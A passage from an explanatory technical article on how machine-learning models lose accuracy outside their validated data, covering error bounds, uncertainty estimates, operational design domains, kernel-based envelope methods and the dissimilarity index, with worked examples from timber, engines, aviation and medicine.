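*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) turned this reasoning into a method for dividing a loss of accuracy among the three causes. Here P is the original population, Q is the new one, and R_P and R_Q are the average losses at each input in the two populations. Analysts can compare R_P with R_Q only at inputs that occur in both populations, so the method constructs a shared population S, which gives most weight to inputs that are frequent in both. E_P, E_Q and E_S are averages over the three populations. The change in average loss, E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P], is the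 sum of the three terms in this table, because the intermediate quantities cancel.

| Cause | Term | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on cases that were always hard | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | Reweight the original data to resemble the new population, and refit |
| Changed relation between input and outcome | E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] | Collect outcomes from the new population, or add inputs that explain the difference |
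| Inputs that were rare or absent before | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | Collect cases of the missing kinds |

The paper's example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70 per cent in West Virginia, where the training data came from, and 61 per cent in Maryland. Accuracy may have been lower in Maryland because more people there are of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia. It may also have been lower because people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states, or because Maryland has groups that hardly appear in the West Virginia data.

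The method needs known outcomes from the new population, so it can explain a loss of accuracy but cannot predict one. It also cannot fully separate the causes of a loss on unfamiliar inputs. There is no value of R_P for six-metre beams, so if the formula fails on them, the comparison cannot show whether long beams obey a different relation or the formula never described the original relation properly. Averages can also hide large changes that affect few people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore first identifies subgroups with a large loss of accuracy, then looks for the reasons.

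A changed relation between inputs and outcomes (concept shift) is the hardest of the three to notice, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a formal reason. More inputs without outcomes improve the estimate of p(*x*), but they cannot show how inputs and outcomes are now related unless a further assumption links the old population to the new. Measures of distance between inputs have the same limitation.

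### A straight line fitted to a curve

Unfamiliar inputs can ruin a prediction even when there is no noise and the relation stays the same. Suppose that the truth is y = x² and that somebody fits a straight line by least squares to cases spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The slope of the line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the means of the data, x = 1/2 and y = 1/3, so the model is

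y = x − 1/6.

The line's error, truth minus prediction, is x² − x + 1/6. The mean squared error between x = 0 and x = 1 is 1/180, so the RMSE is 0.075. The line accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in y, and many people would accept that fit.

| x | Truth | Prediction | Error | Size of error relative to RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
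| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 29 |

Nothing in the test data indicates what happens in the last three rows. A fresh set of cases between 0 and 1 would produce the same RMSE, and a larger set would only make that figure more precise. Improving the fit inside the range does not solve the problem either. A plot of the errors would show that the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so someone might replace it with the curve y = x². Suppose, however, that the truth follows x² only up to 1 and then continues as the straight line y = x. The curve would fit every test case perfectly but be wrong by 2 at x = 2, where the original line would be wrong by only 0.17. Testing between 0 and 1 cannot show whether the truth continues as x² or as y = x, because the two possibilities are identical in that range.

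Flexible models have this problem too. ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, can follow a curve closely where they have data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that outside the training range their predictions "quickly become linear" along any direction from the origin, and proved this for networks with two layers. Such a network could learn x² almost perfectly between 0 and 1 and still continue as a straight line beyond 1. The same paper found that these networks extrapolate well when the true relation is linear. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that the theorem does not automatically extend to the smoother units in many current networks.

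Models of the same type can also disagree on cases unlike their training data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train several models that perform about equally well on familiar cases but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. The model with the best test score would not necessarily be the most reliable on the unfamiliar cases.

### How distance limits the error

In the table, the error at 1.2 is much smaller than at 2. The error is limited near the data if neither the true values nor the model's predictions can change too quickly.

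Let *f* be the truth, *g* the model, *x* a new case, and *x*₀ the nearest case in the reference set, which is the set of stored cases used to measure distance. Let *d* be the distance between *x* and *x*₀, and e(*x*₀) the size of the model's error at *x*₀. Suppose that the truth changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the model by at most M. These limits are called Lipschitz constants.

The gap between truth and prediction at *x* cannot be larger than the sum of three smaller gaps. From *f*(*x*) to *f*(*x*₀), the truth changes by at most L·*d*. From *f*(*x*₀) to *g*(*x*₀), the gap is the known error e(*x*₀). From *g*(*x*₀) to *g*(*x*), the model changes by at most M·*d*. Therefore

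|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ e(*x*₀) + (L + M) · *d*.

In the example, the slope of x² reaches 4 at x = 2, so L = 4 on the range from 0 to 2. The line has a slope of 1, so M = 1. If the nearest reference case is at x = 1, with an error of 0.17, the bound at x = 2 is 0.17 + (4 + 1) × 1 = 5.17. The actual error is 2.17, well below the bound.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses a tighter version of the bound to keep robots where a learned model of their movement is reliable. It replaces L + M with one constant for how fast the error can change, which is often smaller because the true values and the model's predictions tend to rise and fall together. In the example, this constant is 3 instead of 5, which lowers the bound to 3.17. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) writes the same bound explicitly for the closest data point.

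The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller. If the true relationship continued as y = x beyond 1, for example, the straight line's error would stay at 0.17 however far away the new cases were. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), whose dissimilarity index for environmental maps is a standardised form of *d*, also point out in *Predicting into Unknown Space?* that a case far from the data need not have a large error. The bound rises with distance whatever the values of L and M, so distance can serve as a warning even if nobody knows them, but calculating the maximum error at a given distance requires both constants.

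The bound also assumes that outcomes have no noise. Two beams with identical measurements may break at different loads, and no finite L allows for this difference because the distance between the inputs is zero. Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of L may then have no upper limit. With noisy outcomes, the bound can at best cover the average outcome for each input, not the additional variation from noise.

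The bound also assumes that the reference case and the new case obey the same relation. A beam weakened by fungus can be at zero distance from a sound beam in the test, and the bound then wrongly implies that the model's error is no larger for the weakened beam than for the sound one.

The remaining assumption, that L is known, causes the most trouble in practice, because L cannot be determined from data inside the envelope. M is easier to find, since anyone with the model can run it on new inputs. Between 0 and 1, the slope of x² never exceeds 2. Someone who took L = 2 from these data would calculate an error ceiling of 9.17 at x = 4, where the actual error is 12.17. The tighter version fails much sooner. Inside the range, the straight line's error changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, which gives a ceiling of 0.37 at x = 1.2, where the actual error is 0.41.

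Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that sampling only part of the input space can give a lower limit for the Lipschitz constant L but not an upper one. L is the steepest change anywhere in that space, and the true function may be steeper in the unsampled part. Knuth and colleagues do estimate a constant that is large enough with a chosen probability, but only by sampling the real system throughout the region where they want to trust the model. To do the same, the sawmill would have to break long beams. Otherwise, L has to come from knowledge outside the test data, such as the mechanics of how strength falls with length.

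### Why a model's own uncertainty may not widen

Many models give an interval with each prediction, meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. This interval does not always widen when an input is unfamiliar, so users may still need a separate measure of the input's distance from the data. In the first figure of Meyer and Pebesma's paper, the interval of a linear regression widens as inputs move away from the centre of the data, but that of a random forest keeps the same width everywhere beyond the data, even though its predictions there become highly unreliable.

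A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into ranges and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each range. The outermost range has no outer limit, so a tree's prediction stays the same however far an input goes past the last dividing point. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions, and the interval in this figure comes from their spread, so neither changes once the input is past every tree's last dividing point. For example, a forest trained on x² between 0 and 1 would predict slightly less than 1 at both x = 1.2 and x = 2, with identical intervals, although the true values are 1.44 and 4.

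The spread in a random forest measures how much its trees' predictions differ, but those predictions can all be wrong in the same way. In one of Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, which predicted an invented environmental variable across Europe, the map of this spread looked very different from the map of the forest's actual errors.

A prediction interval may widen outside the envelope and still be far too narrow. The usual formula for linear regression allows for scatter around the line and for uncertainty about its slope and height, but it assumes that the true relation is a straight line. With 100 evenly spread cases in the example above, the 95 per cent interval grows from about ±0.15 in the middle of the data to ±0.17 at x = 2, where the prediction is wrong by 2.17.

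Gaussian processes predict from nearby cases and, where there are none, return to a default value with a wider interval. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found that their intervals contained the true value more often than those of other methods when the shift was severe. But in one test, a Gaussian process achieved this with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes, which the paper calls "a correct but useless statement". How fast the intervals widen depends on an assumption about how quickly cases stop resembling each other. People cannot check this assumption where the original data do not reach, and they cannot learn L for the same reason.

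Another common approach is to train several neural networks separately and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The results are mixed:

- *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used five networks to predict how fast the plasma in a fusion device becomes unstable. Disagreement increased with distance from the centre of the training data (rank correlation 0.73), but the intervals still missed too many of the most extreme cases.
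- *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested networks that predict the energy of groups of atoms. Beyond the training data, the uncertainty at first rose more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or even fell while the error went on growing.

A user can correct the intervals using held-out cases. Conformal prediction, for instance, adjusts the intervals until they contain the required share of known outcomes. But the held-out cases also come from inside the envelope. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compared four methods, one of them conformal, on a simple curve. All four gave similar intervals where there were training data and visibly different ones elsewhere. The accuracy of a stated uncertainty is therefore known only inside the envelope, as was Crater's tendency to overpredict.

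### Measured losses: a marine engine and aircraft images

*Datasets envelope impact on marine engines prognostics and health management models accuracy* (Jeon and Theotokatos, 2023) tests a model outside its envelope and measures how much accuracy it loses. The model predicts the future condition of an exhaust valve in a ship's engine, on a scale from 0 (faulty) to 1 (healthy). A neural network estimates the valve's condition from eight quantities, including running hours, power, temperatures and pressures, and a standard forecasting method then projects that condition into the future.

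All the data came from a detailed simulation of the engine, with 500 samples in each dataset. In the training data, the engine ran at 75 per cent load, only the exhaust valve wore out, and its wear was fairly regular. The researchers tested the model under these conditions and under three more realistic sets of conditions. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average outcome.

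| Dataset | Wear | Engine load | Worn parts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | Regular | 75% | Exhaust valve | 0.998 |
| Irregular wear | Irregular | 75% | Exhaust valve | 0.754 |
| Irregular wear and varying load | Irregular | 70–85% | Exhaust valve | 0.855 |
| Irregular wear and a second worn part | Irregular | 75% | Exhaust and intake valves | 0.707 |

The share of variance the model failed to explain rose from 0.2 per cent to between 14 and 30 per cent. The changes are ordinary, since ships routinely vary their engine load and more than one part wears at a time. The worn intake valve probably changes how the engine's temperatures and pressures relate to the exhaust valve's condition, because it can alter them without any change in the exhaust valve.

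The table does not separate the effects of the individual changes. Varying the load as well as the wear gave a better score than irregular wear alone, which suggests that the losses do not simply add up. R² also depends on how much the outcomes vary in each dataset. Because the data are simulated, the loss on a real ship could be larger or smaller.

The second case uses real satellite images. In *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, Cody, Adams and Beling (2021) trained a neural network to detect aircraft in images from Southern California and then applied it to images from Northern California. Its error rate rose from about 2 per cent on southern images held back from training to about 15 per cent on northern ones, which they considered a failure for military use. The misclassified northern aircraft lay about twice as far from the southern aircraft data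 as the correctly classified ones.

Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *ATTL*, repeated the transfer with 21,151 southern and 10,849 northern images, and accuracy fell from 98 to 92 per cent. The two networks were equally accurate in the south, but one made about twice as many errors as the other in the north. Three quarters of the images in the whole collection contain no aircraft, so a program that always answered "no aircraft" would be right 75 per cent of the time. Compared with that, 85 per cent is a modest result.

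The network trained on the southern images lost accuracy in the north, but the one trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy in the south, even though it had half as many images to learn from. Kuhn remarks in *Assured Autonomy* that this "seems backwards", because more data should help.

Ahamed and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of image each region contains. They computed twelve properties of every image, such as average redness and variation in brightness, and divided each property into three levels. Combined with the presence or absence of an aircraft, this gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible combinations. The northern images include 67 of them, 8 of which never occur in the south. The southern images include 60, of which only 1 is missing in the north. The southern network was therefore tested on more kinds of image that were absent from its training data. This explanation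 is plausible but unproven, since it rests on only one pair of regions, but it is a good reason to judge a test set by the kinds of case it covers as well as by its size.

Cody and colleagues also describe a loss of accuracy that would be hard to foresee from the data available in service. A program that told healthy hydraulic actuators from damaged ones was 98 per cent accurate on the machine it was trained on. After engineers dismantled and rebuilt the machine, the program did barely better than guessing. On a scale where 0 means identical data and 1 means no overlap, the sensor readings from the healthy machine had shifted by 0.22 and those from the damaged machine by 0.54. Operators usually have only healthy readings after a rebuild, so they would see only the smaller shift.

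## Writing down the envelope before the model is used

For the rebuilt hydraulic actuator, a written condition could have given operators a better warning than the sensor readings. If the test record states that the accuracy figure holds only for the machine as it was assembled during the test, anyone who rebuilds the machine has a clear reason to retest the program.

People need to write such conditions down before they use the model. If they wait, they are likely to draw the limits around whatever they already do with it, just as an organisation's marginal boundary moves outward after an uneventful breach. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to certify AI systems that follows this order. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the domain of inputs to be certified before the developer runs the tests. The certificate applies only to inputs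 within that domain, and a change of domain requires a new certificate. They illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system but have not yet certified a real one. They admit that a badly chosen domain would produce a certificate that measures compliance with the wrong thing.

### What to put in the record

A useful record states what the model is for, which conditions matter for that use, what the validated population covered, and what it left out. For the sawmill's formula, it might look like this:

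| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Predicting the breaking load of single spruce beams for house roofs |
| Conditions that matter | Species, drying method, length, thickness, density, moisture, rot, position of the load |
| What the tests covered | 400 sound, air-dried beams of two to four metres, half of them under three metres, all loaded in the middle; number of beams in each band of length, thickness, density and moisture |
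| What the tests left out | Beams over four metres (no customer had ordered any); beams with rot (engineers had sorted them out); loads away from the middle (the test rig could not apply them) |

The intended use comes first because the other entries and some legal duties depend on it. In *Embodied AI in Action*, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) report that a panel of engineers on robots and automated vehicles similarly recommended starting with the use case and defining operating boundaries early. For Crater, an entry limiting the intended use to pre-launch analysis of small debris would have made it obvious that the analysis done while the shuttle was in orbit was a new use, whatever the inputs.

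In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) suggest listing three groups of conditions. Environmental conditions are outside the system, such as air temperature, dust or the brightness of a camera image. Operational conditions describe what the system is doing, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. System health covers worn parts and failed sensors, and is easy to forget because a model's inputs may contain no information about it. The worn intake valve in the marine-engine test was a condition of this kind.

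The third entry should give counts as well as limits, because "two to four metres" would still be true if 399 of the beams had been under three metres and one had been four metres long.

The last entry needs reasons as well as a list, because a reason can stop being true. After the launch films showed foam hitting *Columbia*, someone who read in Crater's record that large debris could never hit the shuttle might have realised that the tests did not cover this strike.

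### Ranges of parameters and relations between them

Makers of automated vehicles already write down much of this in the operational design domain (ODD). In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) divide an ODD into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude, and the allowed range of each. The ontology describes how the parameters relate. For example, a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

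Experts can often give the ranges from general knowledge, but some relations are almost impossible to define in advance, especially those that depend on something as complex as weather. People also leave out relations they could have stated. For example, a volume limit of three cubic inches would have ruled out the untested larger pieces that Crater's separate ranges allowed.

For road vehicles, the OpenODD format sorts operating conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic objects such as other vehicles and pedestrians. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) stresses that the domain's boundaries must be clear, because otherwise nobody can measure how well tests cover it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can list every driving situation, and that a complex operational design domain needs a formal description of objects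 and their logical relations, which a simple tree of categories cannot provide.

An ODD describes what a system is meant to handle, so it can be wider than the validated envelope. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented system that assists with take-off. They give speed as a Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound.

| Region | Mach number | Altitude, feet |
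|---|---|---|
| ODD as specified | 0–0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Region where the learned model may be used | 0–0.4 | 0 to 15,000 |
| ODD as operated, if cargo aircraft use the system | 0–0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 |

The model's region stops at sea level because there was too little data from airports below it, so another part of the system has to handle take-offs from those airports. The last row shows what envelope migration can look like in such a record. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or they overlooked a requirement that will be discovered only in service.

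The example also includes a case that passes every check but should not. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The speed and altitude may both look normal, but a model trained only on data from cooler conditions will respond as if the air were cool. Nobody listed air temperature as a parameter, so no check on the two inputs can detect the problem. Kaakai and colleagues conclude that monitoring in service may never find such cases, and that designers must look for missing parameters beforehand.

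Once the limits are explicit, engineers can build them into the software. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The specification requires the component to mark its output as invalid whenever the inputs are outside the ODD. This signals to the pilot or another system not to rely on that estimate.

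### Finding the gaps in a test set

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to show that their test data cover the whole ODD. Its guidance on AI is still under development, and EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a draft that extends it to more highly automated systems. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note that the guidance does not settle how to demonstrate coverage of the ODD, and they propose a procedure in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*.

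The simplest approach is to divide each parameter into intervals, or bins, and check that every combination of bins contains a test case, but ten parameters with ten bins each give ten billion combinations. Stefani and colleagues first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain. Next, they work out the relations between parameters and use these to remove combinations that cannot occur or do not affect safety. They then divide what remains into bins, with finer bins for the more critical parameters. They require at least one test case in every remaining combination, so the empty combinations show which tests still need to be run.

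They applied this to a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. If the two aircraft will be closest in a few seconds, they can collide only if their altitudes are already close, so large altitude differences need no test. Relations like this reduced the number of combinations by about 60 per cent.

A covered bin is weak evidence by itself. A single case covers a bin even if the model got it wrong, and a wide bin can count as covered when part of its range is untested. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour but not a guarantee of it. The list of empty bins is more useful, because it can go into the record of what the tests left out.

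### Ranges, hulls and kernel regions

If nobody can state how the parameters are related, people can try to draw the region from the validated cases. The method they choose can change which new cases count as inside. Suppose researchers tested a formula for drug doses only on jockeys, who were 150 to 165 cm tall and weighed 50 to 57 kg, and rugby players, who were 180 to 190 cm tall and weighed 95 to 110 kg.

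| New patient | Range check | Convex hull | Kernel region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 cm, 54 kg | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 172 cm, 77 kg | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| 150 cm, 110 kg | Inside | Outside | Outside |

A range check accepts anyone between 150 and 190 cm and between 50 and 110 kg. It checks each input separately, so it accepts every combination of height and weight within those ranges, including combinations far from any in the test, such as that of the short, very heavy patient in the last row.

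The convex hull is the smallest region around the data that has no dents or holes. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. It excludes the empty corner but includes everything between the jockeys and the rugby players, so it accepts the 172 cm patient, whose build is ordinary but was absent from the test. Stefani and colleagues add that a hull does not reflect how densely the data fill it and becomes impractical to compute with many inputs.

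In a kernel region, each validated case has a zone of influence that fades with distance, and a new case falls inside the region if enough influence reaches it. The region can therefore have gaps, holes and curves wherever the data do. The weakness of this method is that someone has to decide how far the influence reaches. Very wide kernels would include even the patient of 172 cm, and very narrow ones would exclude almost everyone. Thresholds on nearest-neighbour distance require the same kind of decision.

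### A kernel region step by step

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, developed a kernel method that determines most of these choices from the data. It uses records from inside the ODD and, if available, some from conditions known to be outside it. The method first puts all parameters on a common scale.

1. Set aside some of the inside records for later. Among the rest, merge records that are identical within the precision of the instruments, so that repeated measurements do not count as extra support. The remaining records are the anchor points.
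2. Give each anchor a local affinity, which is 1 at the anchor and falls toward 0 with distance. For anchor *i*, it is α_i(*x*) = exp(−½ Σ_k (x_k − x_ik)² / w_ik²), where *k* runs over the parameters and w_ik is the kernel's width along parameter *k*. The width is at most √(ln N) times the median distance between an anchor and its nearest neighbour, where N is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors, this is about 2.6 times the median distance. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels, so that a single stray record cannot claim a large region.
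3. Combine the local affinities into one value, α(*x*) = 1 − Π_i (1 − α_i(*x*)), where the product runs over all anchors. If three anchors give a case affinities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. Several weak affinities can therefore add up to a strong one, but the total never exceeds 1.
4. Calculate α at every point known to be outside. If any value is above a chosen limit, take the point with the highest value, find the anchor that contributes most to it, and shrink that anchor's kernel by a fixed factor. Repeat until every outside point is below the limit. Christensen and colleagues prove that this always ends.
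5. Set the threshold for membership using the records from step 1. If there are 999 of them and the user accepts wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of valid cases, the threshold is the 100th-lowest affinity among them. A new case from the same source then has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below it.

The guarantee in the last step limits how often the method rejects valid cases, but not how often it accepts invalid ones.

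The affinity is not a probability either. With hundreds of thousands of anchors, tiny contributions add up, and useful thresholds can be very close to 1. In one of the aviation tests below, the threshold was 0.9923, so a flight state with an affinity of 0.99 was outside the envelope.

### How well the kernel method worked

In tests on artificial regions, Christensen and colleagues knew the true boundary, so they could measure the overlap, which is the area the true and estimated regions share divided by the total area they cover together. They used 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5.

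| True region | Overlap, kernel region | Overlap, convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Banana shape | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Ring | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The hull scored well on the ring only because the hole takes up just a sixteenth of the full disc. It wrongly accepted the entire hole, while the kernel region's errors formed a thin rim along the true boundary.

With the same fixed threshold, the method wrongly accepted 86 per cent of the points outside a region with five parameters. In tests on three regions, including that one, a threshold set as in step 5 wrongly rejected valid cases at about the intended rate and correctly rejected at least 94 per cent of the outside points. The choice of threshold can therefore matter more than the shape of the kernels.

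Christensen and colleagues' method may be little more accurate than a simpler measure. They also ranked points by their distance to nearby data, and on all five artificial regions this separated inside from outside almost exactly as well. They do not claim greater accuracy, but they do claim that their method's result does not depend on the order of the data and that users can force known outside points out of the region.

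The aviation case concerns two parts of a collision-avoidance system, one that tells pilots to climb or descend and one that tells them to turn. Each part has a published ODD consisting only of ranges, which the researchers used as the reference. They built kernel regions from recorded states of the two parts and tested each region on a million states.

| | Climb or descend | Turn |
|---|---|---|
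| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test states inside the published ranges | 79% | 74% |
| Share of accepted states inside the published ranges | over 99% | over 99% |
| Share of states inside the published ranges that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The last two rows use the threshold for wrongly rejecting 10 per cent. The method almost never accepted a state outside the published ranges, but it rejected about half of those inside. Christensen and colleagues explain that large parts of the ranges contain no recorded states. The result is a poor reconstruction of the published ODD, but it is useful for someone recording a validated envelope, because a simple range check would accept all the rejected states inside the ranges although the records contain nothing like them.

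Another test excluded one dangerous region from the ODD, where vertical separation was less than 300 feet and the closest approach was at most eight seconds away. The convex hull of the remaining data accepted 54.7 per cent of new points from this region, and the kernel region accepted 4.2 per cent. When the researchers also supplied known outside points, that figure fell to 0.55 per cent. But those points came from the same dangerous region, and the method is guaranteed to exclude only the outside points it was given, so the kernel region could still include a danger that nobody recorded.

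The method shows where recorded data are dense, which may differ from where the system is safe. Dangerous conditions in the records become part of the region unless somebody labels them as outside. The anchors in the aviation case are recorded states, not cases in which somebody compared a model's output with the correct answer. To draw a validated envelope, a user would have to use only validated cases as anchors. The researchers did not test the effect of wrong labels or of a shift between development and operation. A careless choice of scale can also distort the region. In the turning system, headings of 179 and −179 degrees are two degrees apart, but the method treats them as 358 degrees apart.

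### Do human descriptions fit a neural network?

An ODD in terms of rain, fog and road type assumes that these conditions determine how well the model works. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, dispute this for neural networks. A camera image reaches the network as an array of numbers, and the differences that affect its output may have no everyday name. Fog is hard for human drivers but may not be as hard for the network, which may instead fail on a clear day because of something a person would hardly notice. In their example, an image-recognition program labelled a painting on the side of a building as a bus, in a scene that an ODD of "urban streets in daylight" would include.

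Ryan and McDermid also cite the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system kept reclassifying the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost track of the person's path. They argue that a more detailed ODD and more training data would close a few such gaps at high cost and might create false confidence. They suggest starting from the human description, then probing the trained model to find where it works, and using the result to plan safeguards. But they offer no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible this is.

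The examples show that a system can fail inside a domain described in human terms, so passing an ODD check is not enough. The check can still help, because a person can state in a few words conditions that a model's inputs may not reveal, such as the actuator's rebuild, the rot in the timber and the temperature of the air.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for using several checks together. Its example is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. One monitor checks stated conditions, such as the aircraft's position and the weather. Another compares the image with the training data, and a third checks the network's internal activity or output for signs of an error. A monitor of stated conditions can miss failures specific to the network, while monitors that learn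 from data often don't account for the wider system and its hazards. The third monitor is separate because a network can also succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones.

Dario and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task, yet must then specify the domain in which the model works. Engineers can partly address this by translating limits on operating conditions into limits on the model's inputs. For the landing system, earlier researchers converted limits on the aircraft's position into limits on the runway's geometry in the image, then checked whether a set of landing images represented them. This works for position because the camera's geometry is known. No comparable formula gives the effect of every kind of haze or worn runway paint, so engineers need test images as well as a written limit for those conditions.

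## Computing the distance from a new case to the validated data

A written record of the envelope lists its limits and gaps, but someone deciding about a particular case also needs to know how far that case is from those in the test.

Meyer and Pebesma developed a procedure for measuring this distance, originally for environmental maps. To make such a map, researchers take measurements at a limited number of sites, train a model on them, and use the model to predict values for the rest of the map. One global map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms, shows predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia although its training data include no sites there.

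The procedure gives each new case a dissimilarity index (DI). Cases with a DI below a threshold fall within the area of applicability (AOA), where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average. Cross-validation means dividing the training data into parts, called folds, and predicting each fold with a model trained on the others. The AOA is a region of inputs, so calculating it does not require a map. Meyer and Pebesma expect the procedure to work for other kinds of data but did not test this.

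### The dissimilarity index step by step

1. Standardise each input. For input *j*, subtract the mean m_j and divide by the standard deviation σ_j, both taken from the training data: s_j = (x_j − m_j)/σ_j. A difference of 1 then means one standard deviation, whatever the unit.
2. Multiply each standardised input by its importance in the model, w_j.
3. Calculate the distance from the new case *a* to every reference case *b*, d(a, b) = √(Σ_j (w_j·s_aj − w_j·s_bj)²), and keep the smallest. This is the nearest-neighbour distance, d_min.
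4. Divide it by d̄, the average distance over all pairs of training cases, measured with the same weights: DI = d_min / d̄.
5. Compare the DI with the threshold. If it is higher, the case is outside the AOA.

A DI of 0 means the new case has the same inputs as a reference case. A DI above 1 means the new case is further from its nearest reference case than two training cases are from each other on average.

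The weights stop irrelevant inputs from dominating the distance. Meyer and Pebesma estimated an input's importance by shuffling its values among the cases and measuring how much the model's mean squared error rose. In one of their simulated maps, the correlation between the DI and the size of the actual error was 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without. They concede that weighting "lacks a formal statistical argument", and the 2021 version of their paper adds that different estimates of importance lead to different AOAs. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026) follows the same five steps to find where in the Carpathian Mountains a forest model applies, but takes its weights from "gain", a measure of how much each input improves the model's fit during training.

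The means and standard deviations have to stay fixed after validation. If a hospital recalculated the standard deviation of age every year from its current patients, an influx of very old patients would raise it, and those patients would then seem closer to the reference set.

### A patient of 85

In an invented example, a hospital model predicts a patient's risk from age and creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The standard deviations in the training data are 10 years for age and 0.3 milligrams per decilitre for creatinine. The weights are 0.5 for age and 1 for creatinine. A new patient is 85 with a creatinine of 1.6, and the nearest reference patient is 75 with a creatinine of 1.3.

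The ages differ by 10/10 = 1 standard deviation, which counts as 0.5 after weighting. The creatinine values differ by 0.3/0.3 = 1 standard deviation, which counts as 1. The distance is √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12. If the average distance between training patients is 1.3, the DI is 1.12/1.3 = 0.86. With a threshold of 0.5, the new patient is outside the AOA.

Suppose the reference set also contains a 60-year-old patient with a creatinine of 1.6, and the hospital considers other weights for age but keeps the weight for creatinine at 1.

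| Weight of age | Distance to the 75-year-old | Distance to the 60-year-old | Average distance in training data | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.50 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.23 |

Doubling the weight of age hardly changes the DI, because the average distance grows along with the patient's own. Cutting the weight to 0.1 moves the patient inside the threshold, because the nearest reference patient is now the 60-year-old with the same creatinine. The hospital would also have to recalculate the threshold for the new weights, but the patient would be outside again only if the threshold fell by more than half.

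If age really has little effect on the outcome, accepting this patient is reasonable. But a model learns how much age matters from its training data. If almost all the training patients were between 55 and 75, age might seem unimportant only because the data contain too few older patients to show its effect.

Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the DI. If a software update halved every importance value, the distance would fall to 0.56 and the average to 0.65, leaving the DI at 0.86. Someone who still divided by the old average of 1.3 would get a DI of 0.43 and wrongly accept the patient.

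### Why the threshold comes from cross-validation

The threshold has to match the error figure that people want to rely on. During cross-validation, the model predicts each training case after learning only from the other folds, so Meyer and Pebesma calculate each training case's DI from its distance to the nearest case in a different fold. These DIs measure how dissimilar the predicted cases were from the data the model had learned from when the error figure was produced. As Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) explain in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, the figure does not hold for more dissimilar cases because the model was not tested on such cases during cross-validation.

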